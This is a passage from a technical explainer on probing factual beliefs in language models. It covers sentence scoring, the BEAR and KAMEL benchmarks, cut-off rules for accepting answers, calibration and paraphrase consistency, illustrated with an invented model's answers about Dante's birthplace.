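| Rome | 0.06 | 0.060 | −2.81 | −2.81 |
| Verona | 0.04 × 0.95 | 0.038 | −3.27 | −1.64 |

The sum ranks the cities in order of probability. The mean puts the less probable Verona ahead of Rome because "ona" is almost certain after "Ver", which raises the average. The mean generally gave worse results in tests by Wiland and colleagues, who recommend the sum.

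Scoring whole sentences also lets the answer go anywhere in the sentence. In "Ravenna is the city where Dante died", the model scores "Dante" given the earlier words, including "Ravenna". But the total also includes the probability that a text begins with "Ravenna", which lowers the scores of rarely mentioned cities. Putting the answer at the end avoids this.

A masked model has no fixed order in which to multiply probabilities. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, instead hide each token in turn, predict it from all the others and add up the results. This is the pseudo-log-likelihood:

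$$\text{PLL}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

Here $x_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token $t$. The score is "pseudo" because these terms don't multiply out to the probability of the sentence. It is also slow to compute. A sentence of eight tokens with 20 possible answers takes 160 passes through a masked model, compared with 20 through an autoregressive one.

Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that this formula inflates the scores of words that the model splits. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and "so" is easy to guess when the other two pieces are visible. Their correction also hides the later tokens of the same word:

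$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(x) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t=1}^{|w|} \log P(x_{w_t} \mid x_{\setminus w_{\ge t}})$$

The outer sum runs over the words of the sentence, the inner sum runs over the tokens of each word, and $x_{\setminus w_{\ge t}}$ is the sentence without token $t$ of word $w$ and the tokens after it in that word. Suppose the invented model gives "Raven" a probability of 0.80 when "na" is visible and 0.10 when it is hidden, and gives "na" a probability of 0.95 after "Raven". The original formula gives "Ravenna" 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, while the corrected one gives it 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. On Kauf and Ivanova's main test sentences, the original formula tended to rate longer sentences as more probable, when they should be less probable, and the correction reversed this. However, the correction only hides tokens within the same word. "Buenos" is still easy to guess when "Aires" is visible, so names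 of several words keep some of their advantage.

In a masked model's score, every term can change with the answer, even the terms for the subject. For example, a model that links Ravenna to Dante will give "Dante" a higher probability in "[MASK] died in Ravenna.", which raises the score for Ravenna. Wiland and colleagues tried scoring only the answer's tokens, which is much faster, but accuracy dropped significantly, perhaps partly because this leaves out the link from the answer back to the subject.

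### BEAR: choosing among complete statements

The BEAR test applies these formulas to a fixed list of possible answers. It scores each statement with the corrected pseudo-log-likelihood for masked models and the ordinary log-likelihood for autoregressive models. In an example from Wiland and colleagues, four statements about the capital of Uganda have these log-likelihoods: Kampala −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. Kampala has the highest score, so the model's answer counts as correct.

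The standard version has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, and a larger version has 40,916 facts in 78 relations. In 46 of the 60 relations, several subjects can share an object, and the model chooses among 5 to 25 objects, about 23 on average. In the other 14, each subject has its own object, and the model chooses among 60. Each relation has three templates.

Wiland and colleagues selected the facts to rule out several shortcuts to a high score. They balanced the answers within each relation and removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its maker. They also left out relations that change quickly, such as place of residence, and allowed only one correct object per fact.

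They tested 22 models. These pairs have similar numbers of parameters:

| Model | Kind | Parameters | BEAR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | masked | 109 million | 18.4% |
| OPT-125m | autoregressive | 125 million | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | masked | 355 million | 21.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | autoregressive | 355 million | 19.0% |
| OPT-13b | autoregressive | 13 billion | 45.4% |
| Llama-2-13b | autoregressive | 13 billion | 66.9% |

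Wiland and colleagues see a slight advantage for masked models when sizes are equal. The evidence is thin, since RoBERTa-base and OPT-125m have the same number of parameters and the same score, 16.4%. Scores rose with size within every family, but the last two rows show that other factors matter too. Newer models don't always score higher either. When Kissling and colleagues ran BEAR in 2026, mainly to study calibration, Qwen3.5-9B reached 51.0% and Gemma-3-12b 53.9%, both well below Llama-2-13b from 2023.

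### KAMEL: producing the answers

BEAR shows the model the right answer among the alternatives. *KAMEL* (Kalo and Fichtel, 2022) gives autoregressive models the harder task of generating the answer themselves. Its test set has 46,800 questions, 200 for each of 234 relations, and the answers can be names of any length, numbers, or lists of up to ten items. Up to ten solved examples from the same relation precede each question and show the model how to separate its answers and where to stop.

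The scoring gives partial credit. Asked what languages Natalie Portman speaks, a model might answer English, Spanish, French and Italian, when the record lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. Three of its four answers are right, so its precision is 75%, and it found three of the five recorded languages, so its recall is 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

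The best model, OPT-13b, averaged 17.6% on KAMEL and 52.9% on LAMA. Part of that gap comes from KAMEL's wider range of relations, but the model still scored only 24.0% on KAMEL for the 40 shared relations. KAMEL includes obscure subjects and long names, and most of its questions about shared borders concern small municipalities. Always giving the most frequent answer from the training examples would score 9.7%. The highest score, 93% on "animal breed", means little because most of the animals are racehorses and the answer is nearly always "Thoroughbred".

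The models scored a little above 5% on questions with two correct answers and between 1% and 5% on questions with more than two. Kalo and Fichtel point out that the randomly chosen examples often contained only one answer each, which gave little indication that the model should list several. The low scores therefore don't show that the models had no information about the other answers. For a relation that can have several correct answers, the examples should include lists of different lengths.

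BEAR keeps about a third of KAMEL's 234 relations. With the same parameters, OPT-13b scores 45.4% on BEAR and 17.6% on KAMEL. BEAR's easier facts explain some of the gap. The difference in task explains some of the rest, because a model can rank the right statement first in a list and still fail to produce the answer unaided.

### Synonyms and candidate sets

A language model assigns probability to strings of text, not to the things they name, so when an object has several common names, its probability is split among them. Suppose a model completes a sentence about somebody's citizenship with "Canada" at 25%, "America" at 14%, "the USA" at 13% and "the United States" at 12%. "Canada" ranks first, although the three names for the United States add up to 39%. Kauf and Ivanova warn that the number of available synonyms, as with "computer" and "laptop", affects sentence scores of every kind.

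The remedy is to collect all the names $A(o)$ of an object $o$ and add up their probabilities:

$$P(o) = \sum_{a \in A(o)} P(a)$$

Each $a$ must be a complete answer, or the probability of "New York" will include that of "New York City". Accepting alternative names is a weaker remedy because it changes which answers are marked correct but not how they are ranked, though it still raised OPT-13b's score on KAMEL from 16.1% to 17.6%. BEAR scores one statement for each object, so an object with several common names can rank below one with a single name.

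The candidate set, the list of answers being compared, also affects the result. In the Uganda example, applying softmax to the four log-likelihoods gives Kampala 65% and Bandar Seri Begawan 26%. Without Bandar Seri Begawan, Kampala's share rises to 88%, although the model's score for the Kampala sentence is the same. Accuracy also depends on the candidate set. On BEAR's relations with 60 options, GPT-2 large scored 20.1%, but it scored 49.0% when Kissling and colleagues cut the list to five randomly chosen options. The score for blind guessing rose from 1.7% to 20%. A percentage or a first place therefore means little unless the tester also reports the candidate set.

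Leaving a candidate off the list doesn't change the order of the others, but it can hide the belief the tester is looking for. If the invented model ranked Siena first as Dante's birthplace, a tester who scored only Florence, Rome and Venice would miss it. It is safer for the tester to start with an open question or an unrestricted blank and collect the top answers of the right type. The tester then adds the recorded object and some plausible alternatives, and scores the whole set.

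### When the provider withholds the probabilities

Some services return only text. The tester can then ask the same question many times, each time in a new conversation, and count the answers. If $c$ out of $n$ replies give a particular answer, its estimated probability is $\hat{p} = c/n$, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Suppose that the invented model, asked 100 times where Dante died, answers "Ravenna" 45 times and "Rome" 35 times (again, invented figures). The standard error for "Ravenna" is about 5 percentage points. The lead of 10 points has a larger error, because a reply that goes to one city can't go to the other:

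$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2) = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}_1 + \hat{p}_2 - (\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_2)^2}{n}} \approx 0.089$$

The lead is barely larger than its standard error, so the two cities could easily be tied. With 400 replies in the same proportions, the error would fall to 4.4 points and the lead would be more convincing. Halving the error takes four times as many replies.

One advantage of counting over reading token probabilities is that the tester can group "Florence", "Florence, Italy" and "He was born in Florence" together, which handles both synonyms and long answers.

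The counts also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature is a number that divides the model's scores before softmax. At 1, the replies follow the model's own probabilities. Lower values make the leading answer appear more often than its probability would predict. At 0, the model in principle gives the same reply every time, so 100 replies carry no more information than one. Settings that discard unlikely tokens also distort the bottom of the list. If the service adds hidden instructions, or the model reasons before it replies, the counts reflect those as well as the model's prediction at the blank.

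Sampling is also poor at finding answers far down the list. If an answer never appears in $n$ replies, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about $3/n$, or 3% for 100 replies. An answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies.

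## Choosing which ranked answers count as believed

A ranked list doesn't separate the answers a model believes from those that merely fit the blank, so the tester has to choose a cutoff. Suppose a model's four most probable answers to "Dante was born in [MASK]." are Rome (0.22), Florence (0.18), Italy (0.12) and Venice (0.06). The model counts as believing that Dante was born in Florence if the tester accepts the top two answers, but not if the tester accepts only the first.

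### Four rules applied to one list

Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, compared several rules for this job. Write $p(o)$ for the probability of answer $o$, and number the answers $o_1, o_2, \dots$ from the most probable to the least. Four of the rules are:

- Top-k accepts $o_1$ to $o_k$, whatever their probabilities.
- Minimum probability accepts every answer with $p(o) \ge x$.
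- Cumulative probability adds up the probabilities from the top and accepts $o_j$ as long as $\sum_{i=1}^{j} p(o_i) \le x$.
- The count question asks the model how many answers there are, for example with "Italy borders a total of [MASK] countries". If the most probable number is $n$, the tester accepts the first $n$ answers.

The first three rules give these results on the Dante list:

| Rule | Setting | Accepted answers |
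|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 1 | Rome |
| Top-k | k = 3 | Rome, Florence, Italy |
| Minimum probability | x = 0.20 | Rome |
| Minimum probability | x = 0.15 | Rome, Florence |
| Minimum probability | x = 0.10 | Rome, Florence, Italy |
| Cumulative probability | x = 0.20 | none |
| Cumulative probability | x = 0.30 | Rome |
| Cumulative probability | x = 0.50 | Rome, Florence |

The top-1 rule excludes Florence, although it is only four points behind Rome. The top-3 rule includes both, but Dante can't have been born in two cities. It also includes Italy, which is compatible with either city, so Italy's 0.12 doesn't favour one over the other. None of these rules account for which answers exclude each other, so the tester has to work that out separately.

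A minimum probability above 0.5 rules out contradictions, because two answers can't both have more than half of the probability, but it would also exclude every answer on this list.

Singhania and colleagues included the cumulative rule because it can keep a group of answers with similar, moderate probabilities. But it is a poor test of belief, because it can reject an answer for being too probable. With x = 0.20, it accepts nothing from the Dante list because Rome alone exceeds the limit. A limit of 0.90 would accept Florence if the model gave it a probability of 0.60, but reject it at 0.95.

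A person has only one birthplace, so when the blank is Dante's birthplace, only the model's top-ranked answer counts as believed (the top-1 rule).

### How the rules performed when several answers are correct

Singhania and colleagues tested the rules on BERT-large with seven multi-valued relations from LAMA, such as the neighbours of a country and the languages a person speaks. For each relation, they took about 200 popular subjects and their complete lists of correct objects from Wikidata. They wrote 50 templates per relation and used the one that gave the best lists. They took BERT's 500 most probable words for each blank and removed common function words and words of the wrong type, which left about 120. They fitted each rule's settings separately for each relation, on subjects they kept out of the final test.

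These are the average scores in percent, with precision, recall and F1 calculated as for KAMEL:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 54.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| Minimum probability | 57.9 | 59.2 | 47.4 |
| Cumulative probability | 43.8 | 51.1 | 34.4 |
| Count question | 27.7 | 59.5 | 35.1 |

The ceiling is an F1 of 61.3, which is what someone with the answer key would get by picking the best k for each subject. It is well below 100 because BERT's lists are themselves faulty. BERT ranked about 27% of the correct objects too low for the best cut-off to include them, and it didn't produce another 28% at all. (A further rule, which had BERT judge each candidate with a yes or no, scored only 8.0.)

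The paper is inconsistent about which rule scored best. In the abstract, Singhania and colleagues attribute the score of 49.5 to a threshold on likelihood, which would be the minimum-probability rule. In the results table, top-k has the 49.5 and the threshold has 47.4. They also call top-k the best method when discussing the results, so the abstract appears to be wrong.

Top-k's lead is also less solid than the averages suggest. The appendix to *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models* gives the fitted settings, shown here with the F1 scores from the results table:

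| Relation | Fitted k | F1 with top-k | Fitted minimum | F1 with minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements in a compound | 4 | 68.0 | 0.02 | 65.4 |
| Neighbours of a country | 3 | 54.2 | 0.05 | 55.4 |
| Official languages | 1 | 80.1 | 0.22 | 80.5 |
| Instruments played | 2 | 38.8 | 0.12 | 39.1 |
| Languages spoken | 4 | 55.1 | 0.05 | 60.0 |
| Occupations | 8 | 27.3 | 0 | 6.1 |
| Neighbours of a state or province | 5 | 22.9 | 0.04 | 24.9 |

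The minimum-probability rule scored higher than top-k on five of the seven relations. Its average was lower because of occupations, where the fitted minimum was so low that it rounded to zero and the rule accepted nearly every answer. Without occupations, the minimum-probability rule would average 54.2 and top-k would average 53.2.

The template caused the trouble with occupations. It was "[X] is a well-known [MASK]", with no full stop. For the novelist Neil Gaiman, BERT's top answers were sensible ("author" and "writer"), but each had a probability of only about 0.001. Top-k can still use such a list because it ignores the size of the probabilities, whereas a minimum probability works only if they are on a similar scale from one subject to the next. With "[X] is a [MASK]." the minimum rule's score on occupations rose from 6.1 to 25.4. With a different set of templates overall, it averaged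 51.3, compared with 49.5 for top-k, but Singhania and colleagues don't report top-k's score on those templates, so this doesn't show that the minimum is the better rule. It does show that a cut-off has to be fitted to the template as well as the relation, and fitted again even if only the punctuation changes.

The count question failed for a different reason. Singhania and colleagues attribute the rule's high recall to BERT almost always predicting a count above ten, but the appendix doesn't support this. When they read the answer as a numeral, the average was above ten for only three of the seven relations. When they read it as a word such as "three", every average was below five. For a country's neighbours, BERT's average was 2.5 in words and 13.4 in numerals. These numbers would be closer if BERT had a stable belief about how many neighbours a country has, so the rule relies on a count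 that is itself uncertain.

### Why one cut-off can't fit every subject

BERT's top four answers for Singapore were its four official languages: English at 0.70, Malay at 0.18, Chinese at 0.03 and Tamil at 0.03. The fitted minimum of 0.22 and the fitted k of 1 both accept only English. A minimum low enough to accept Tamil would cause errors such as accepting English for Bolivia, where it is not an official language. BERT gave English 0.07 there and Spanish 0.90.

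A minimum probability of $x$ can accept at most $1/x$ answers, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. With $x = 0.22$, the limit is four. In this dataset, Wikidata lists eleven official languages for South Africa. A model that divided its probability evenly among all eleven would give each about 0.09, and the rule would reject all of them.

The same probability can also mean different things for different subjects. BERT gave Austria a probability of 0.12 as a neighbour of Germany, and it gave Gibraltar the same probability as a neighbour of Malta, an island about 1,800 kilometres away. Any minimum probability would therefore accept both answers or reject both, although only Austria is correct.

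The same problem occurs with newer models. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built a test of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two years, so widening the range of years adds correct answers without changing the wording much. They sampled several replies to each question and measured confidence by how far the replies agreed. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 48.0% with one correct answer to 61.7% with six, but confidence fell from 51.3% to 35.9% because the replies varied between different correct answers.

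As the number of correct answers to a question rose, confidence fell on almost all of the 15 measures that Wang and colleagues tried, and it fell further in larger models. From questions with one correct answer to questions with six, the agreement measure dropped by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 points for the 8-billion one. Wang and colleagues think this is because the larger model knows more of the correct answers and so alternates between more of them. If so, a fixed cut-off will miss more of what a model believes as the model gets better.

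Wang and colleagues instead add up the probabilities of the sampled answers rather than relying on the leading one. They judged each measure by how often a correctly answered question gets higher confidence than a wrongly answered one, where guessing would give 50%. On a mixture of all the question types, the sum reached 76.7% and agreement 75.3%, a small gain. The sum describes the question as a whole, so a tester who wants to know whether a model believes a particular statement still has to look at the separate answers. In the Dante list, Rome and Florence add up to 0.40, but that total doesn't show that the model believes either answer. To count the answers that a model knows, Wang and colleagues go back to a minimum probability of 0.1, because rarer answers may come up by chance.

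Another idea is to have an autoregressive model list several answers and read off the probability of each. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, explain why those probabilities aren't comparable. They studied how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, the feed-forward layers raised the scores of all three answers, including any already given. Late in the network, the attention layers then lowered the scores of the earlier answers so that the model wouldn't repeat them.

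When a model writes a list of answers, the probability of the second item depends on the first. If the list already contains "Latin", a high probability for "Italian" is partly due to the model being unlikely to repeat "Latin". To get comparable scores, the tester can read the candidates' probabilities before the model has written any item, or score each candidate in a separate sentence.

### Setting a cut-off for a target precision

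People adding facts to a database care more about avoiding errors than about finding every fact. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) therefore set each relation's probability cut-off to give 90% precision. They sorted BERT's predictions for the relation by probability, went down the list until precision fell below 90%, and used the probability at that point as the cut-off. They then measured recall, the share of recorded facts that BERT got right above the cut-off.

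Suppose 36 of the 40 most probable predictions for a relation are correct, and accepting any more would bring precision below 90%. The tester accepts the first 40. If the relation has 200 recorded facts, recall is 36/200, or 18%.

In practice, BERT recovered very few facts at 90% precision. Veseli and colleagues tested it on 3.9 million facts sampled at random from Wikidata, covering the same 41 relations as LAMA. It recovered 61% of native languages but only 1% of capitals and 0.6% of birthplaces. For 14 relations, including employer and religion, it recovered none. On LAMA, which contains only subjects with a Wikipedia page, it recovered 60% of capitals but only 0.9% of birthplaces, so birthplaces are hard to recover even for better-known subjects.

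Cut-offs set to make 90% of predictions correct among facts already in Wikidata also didn't reliably meet that target for new facts. Veseli and colleagues applied the cut-offs to predictions that were missing from Wikidata, using the best version of BERT they had for each relation, and paid people to check 50 predictions for each of seven relations. The checkers judged 90% of the citizenships to be true or plausible, which matches the target, but only 82% of the native languages and 22% of the product manufacturers.

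Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, repeated the exercise with larger models. Without a cut-off, average precision was 53% for GPT-3, 49% for GPT-4 and 28% for ChatGPT. They could apply a cut-off only to GPT-3, because OpenAI didn't make token probabilities available for the other two. They used the probability of the answer's first token, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide when answers have several tokens. In the invented model's vocabulary, for instance, the score for "Ravenna" would be the probability of "Raven" alone.

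At 90% precision, GPT-3 covered 70% of the list for native languages, 24% for citizenship and 8% for the place where an organisation was founded. The paper's main finding is that GPT-3 could add 27 million facts to Wikidata at 90% precision. That precision is an average weighted by the number of facts each relation would add, and 18 million of the facts are about the language a work is written in. Human checkers found that 92% of a sample of these language facts were correct. Across the 16 relations they checked, accuracy ranged from 14% for capitals to 100% for official languages, with an unweighted average of 74%.

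Veseli and colleagues also gave GPT-3 examples in which the answer was "Don't know", so that it could decline to answer. At 90% precision, coverage for the developers of products rose from 11% to 18%, but coverage for spoken languages fell from 47% to 4%. A model that can decline to answer therefore still needs a cut-off, and may need a new one.

### Why truth is the wrong target for a study of belief

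All of these methods choose the cut-off that best separates true answers from false ones. That makes sense for building a database, but a tester who wants to find out what a model believes needs to count its false beliefs too, and a cut-off chosen this way treats them as errors to remove.

Suppose the invented model names a birthplace for each of ten people and gives the same ten answers however the tester words the sentence. Seven answers are correct, each with a probability of 0.50, and three are wrong, each with a probability of 0.60. When the answers are sorted by probability, the three wrong ones come first, so precision starts at zero and never rises above 70%. No cut-off reaches the 90% target, so the method counts none of the answers as beliefs. Yet the model has ten beliefs by any ordinary standard, although three of them are false.

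A cut-off fitted to the truth can also be too generous. In the BERT study, only 16% of the people in the native-language sample had an English Wikipedia article, but checkers accepted 82% of the answers. Veseli and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to associate names with languages. Guesses based on names can be right often enough to meet a precision target even if BERT has no stored information about the people.

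True facts can still be a useful starting point. If a model correctly completes a fact that its training texts state many times, it probably believes the answer, especially when there are many possible answers and a lucky guess is unlikely. Testers can therefore use well-known facts to estimate roughly what probabilities firmly held answers get with a given template, but not to learn what a firmly held false answer looks like or how to tell belief from guessing. For that, they need evidence about the model's own behaviour, such as whether its answer stays the same when the wording changes.

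### How well confidence matches accuracy

If a probability of 0.8 meant that the model was right 80% of the time, a cut-off would at least have a clear interpretation. Kissling and colleagues tested how close models come to this on BEAR, where the model chooses among complete statements. Their simplest measure applies softmax to the log-likelihoods $\ell$ of the competing statements and takes the largest share:

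$$C_{\text{base}} = \max_i \, \sigma(\ell)_i$$

Here $\sigma$ is the softmax function. A second measure takes the lead over the runner-up:

$$C_{\text{margin}} = \sigma(\ell)_{[1]} - \sigma(\ell)_{[2]}$$

where [1] and [2] mark the largest and second-largest shares.

To score these measures, Kissling and colleagues sorted a model's answers by confidence and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. In each group they compared average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then averaged the differences:

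$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

ACE stands for adaptive calibration error. Zero is perfect, and they count anything below 0.1 as well calibrated. These are the results for some of the 29 models:

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | ACE, largest share | ACE, lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | masked | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.302 |
| ModernBERT-large | masked | 22.0% | 0.400 | 0.254 |
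| Qwen3.5-0.8B | autoregressive | 21.6% | 0.247 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | autoregressive | 51.0% | 0.114 | 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | autoregressive | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-7b | autoregressive | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 |

BERT-large's answers were right 19% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 65%. A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with a correct answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Reporting 50% confidence for every answer would score 0.25, which is better than BERT-large's 0.373 but worse than Llama-3.1-8B's 0.130.

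Model size doesn't fully explain the difference between masked and autoregressive models. ModernBERT-large, a masked model, has almost the same accuracy as Qwen3.5-0.8B but a much larger error. Kissling and colleagues suspect that the scoring formula causes this. A masked model isn't trained to assign a probability to a whole sentence, so the pseudo-log-likelihood can rank statements reasonably well and still give misleading shares.

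On BEAR, the lead was better calibrated than the largest share for every model. Some of that improvement is automatic, because the lead can't exceed the largest share, and lowering the number helps any overconfident model. On a second test, Wiki-FACTOR, which has four options per question, the lead was worse for all six of the newer models in Kissling and colleagues' table, although their text says it was better for all models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the error rose from 0.284 to 0.544. These increases would be expected if the newer models were underconfident on that test. The lead is useful for spotting near-ties, but the tester shouldn't read it as the probability of being right.

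Calibration also depends on the number of options. On BEAR's relations with 60 options, the calibration error of small autoregressive models fell as the researchers added wrong answers, because confidence dropped faster than accuracy. For masked models and larger autoregressive ones, the error levelled off at around 15 to 20 options. With five options, GPT-2 large had an error of 0.33 at 49.0% accuracy. OPT-6.7b had almost the same error, 0.323, at 49.3% accuracy on Wiki-FACTOR's four options. A calibration result for one candidate set is therefore weak evidence about calibration on a much shorter or longer one.

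Kissling and colleagues also added expressions of confidence to the sentence, such as "possibly", "certainly" or "I'm 25% confident that". "Possibly" improved calibration fairly often, but it lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on average. The 25% phrase lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, and by 15 points for Gemma-7b. Testers are better off leaving such expressions out of the template.

A confidence cut-off can still be useful. For most models, the best-calibrated measure averaged confidence over several wordings. When Kissling and colleagues rejected Gemma-7b's answers with an average confidence below 0.1, they discarded less than 30% of the answers and accuracy rose by about 15 points.

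However, calibration compares confidence with truth, so it has the same limitation as a cut-off fitted to true facts. If a model is 90% confident and right half the time, its confidence measure may be faulty or it may firmly hold many false beliefs, and the calibration error is the same either way. Kissling and colleagues also found that more accurate models tended to be better calibrated, and they worry that most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy and not from better confidence estimates. BEAR has no multi-valued relations, so these figures don't apply to questions with several correct answers.

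### A cut-off for the Dante statement

For a single-valued relation such as birthplace, the tester should first remove answers that don't compete with the others. Italy is compatible with Rome, Florence and Venice, so the tester removes it. The remaining three probabilities add up to 0.46, and dividing each by that total gives Rome 48%, Florence 39% and Venice 13%. Rome leads Florence by only 9 points. Three cities are also too few for the shares to mean much, so the tester should add at least a dozen other plausible birthplaces and score the whole set again.

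For a multi-valued relation, requiring a minimum probability makes more sense than requiring a lead over the next answer, because one correct answer doesn't rule out another. The tester has to set the minimum separately for each template, and well below $1/n$, where $n$ is the largest number of correct answers a subject might have.

In either case, it helps to choose the cut-off before looking at the statement under test, and then to report the results at a few nearby values. With a minimum of 0.15, the invented model counts as believing that Dante was born in Florence, but with 0.20 it doesn't. When such a small change alters the result, the ranked list isn't enough to decide whether the model holds the belief. Rome and Florence both remain candidates, and the tester can check which of them the model still gives when the sentence changes.

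## Testing whether the answer survives rewording

If a model has a settled view of where Dante was born, it should give the same answer when the tester rewords the sentence without changing the question. Suppose a tester writes five fill-in-the-blank sentences about the city of Dante's birth, and the invented model completes three with Florence and two with Rome. Florence is the majority answer, but the model's view is far from settled.

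Paraphrase consistency puts a number on this. It is the share of pairs of equivalent sentences to which the model gives the same answer. If a tester asks about one fact in $n$ sentences, and $n_a$ of them get the answer $a$, then

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sum_a n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Five sentences form ten pairs. The three Florence sentences make three matching pairs and the two Rome sentences make one, so consistency is 4/10, or 0.4. Consistency doesn't measure how far ahead the leading answer is. If the model answered Venice for one of the Rome sentences, Florence would lead by two votes instead of one, but consistency would drop to 0.3.

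A consistent answer can also be false. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) gave BERT-large three wordings of a sentence about who made Yahoo! Messenger, and it wrongly filled the blank with "Microsoft" each time. A rule that always gives the relation's most common object is 100% consistent, but it was right on only 23.1% of their facts. High consistency is therefore necessary for a belief, but it doesn't prove that the model has one.

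### ParaRel

To measure consistency across many facts, Elazar and colleagues built ParaRel, a collection of templates covering 38 of the 41 T-REx relations in LAMA. They started from LAMA's own templates, added the LPAQA templates that were correct paraphrases, searched Wikipedia for sentences that connect known subjects and objects, and wrote some more themselves. Two further experts then corrected the list, which has 328 templates, with 2 to 20 for each relation. Graduate students checked a sample and agreed with the experts on 95.5% of the intended paraphrases, although they could reconsider any pair where they had first disagreed.

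The consistency test used the 31 single-valued relations, with the relation's recorded objects as the candidate set. The last column of this table is the share of facts for which every template produced the recorded object:

| Model | Accuracy with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common object | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |
| BERT-base | 45.8% | 58.5% | 27.0% |
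| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

BERT-large gave the right answer on at least one template for 65.7% of the facts. So the share of these facts that it "knows" could be 66%, 48% or 30%, depending on whether the tester requires a right answer on at least one wording, on a particular wording or on all of them.

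With BERT-large, consistency varied widely between relations, from 92% for "capital of" to 44% for "owned by". It was higher for facts that the model got right in at least one wording (65.2%) than for facts it never got right (48.1%). In the second group, almost half of the pairs of wordings produced the same wrong answer. Some of those answers may be false beliefs, and others may just be common objects that BERT favours for any subject.

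Rewording a sentence about someone's birthplace could make BERT-large's answer badly wrong. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, the model correctly gave Amsterdam after "was born in", but it gave Madagascar for "is native to" and Luxembourg for "is a [MASK]-born person". A tester who had tried only the first sentence would have recorded that the model had a correct belief.

Elazar and colleagues also tried to train the inconsistency away. For each pair of templates, they compared the two probability distributions over the candidate set, $Q_n$ and $Q_m$, and penalised the model for any difference:

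$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{n<m} \left[ D_{KL}(Q_n \,\|\, Q_m) + D_{KL}(Q_m \,\|\, Q_n) \right]$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Training BERT-base on three relations, with a penalty based on this divergence added to its usual task of restoring hidden words, raised consistency on 25 other relations from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Only about half of the gain in consistency came from the penalty, because training on the same sentences without it already gave 60.9%.

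Training with the consistency penalty but without the word-restoring task raised consistency to 80.8% and lowered accuracy to 16.9%. The model had learned to repeat itself, so steady answers are weaker evidence of a settled view when a model's developers have trained it for consistency.

### Larger models, retrieval and other languages

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found that some of ParaRel's facts had no single right answer. For instance, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the producer of the SNES-CD, and 280 of the 900 entries for official languages were duplicates. They removed these cases and called the result ParaRel\*, which has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

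On the corrected data, consistency rose slightly with model size. LLaMA, an autoregressive model, went from 67% with 7 billion parameters to 71% with 65 billion, or roughly one point for each doubling. BERT-large scored 60%. Atlas, which retrieved 20 Wikipedia passages and used them to answer, scored highest. Its smaller version reached 74% with only 330 million parameters, and its larger version reached 77%.

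To find out why retrieval helped, Hagström and colleagues controlled which passages Atlas received. When it got the same relevant passages for every wording of a question, consistency rose from 74% to 79%. With the same irrelevant passages every time, consistency fell to about 60%, the level Atlas reached with no passages. So the gain came from having information about the subject. This is a reason for testers to turn retrieval off, since a model given a Wikipedia article on Dante before each answer may be very consistent largely because of the article.

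The scores were lower outside English. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) used five machine-translation systems to translate ParaRel into 45 other languages, then tested two masked models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa. Both averaged 43% across the languages. Multilingual BERT scored about the same in English (53%) and Japanese (52%), but its accuracy was 35% in English and only 15% in Japanese, where it often predicted the same frequent word whatever the wording. If we count only pairs that agreed on the right answer, it scored 28% in English and 10% in Japanese.

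Bad translations explain some of the low scores, but most of the inconsistency seems to come from the models. Native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 languages, rejecting 16% and amending 20% on average. These corrections raised the results by only 1 to 2% in a couple of languages.

### A hundred templates for each relation

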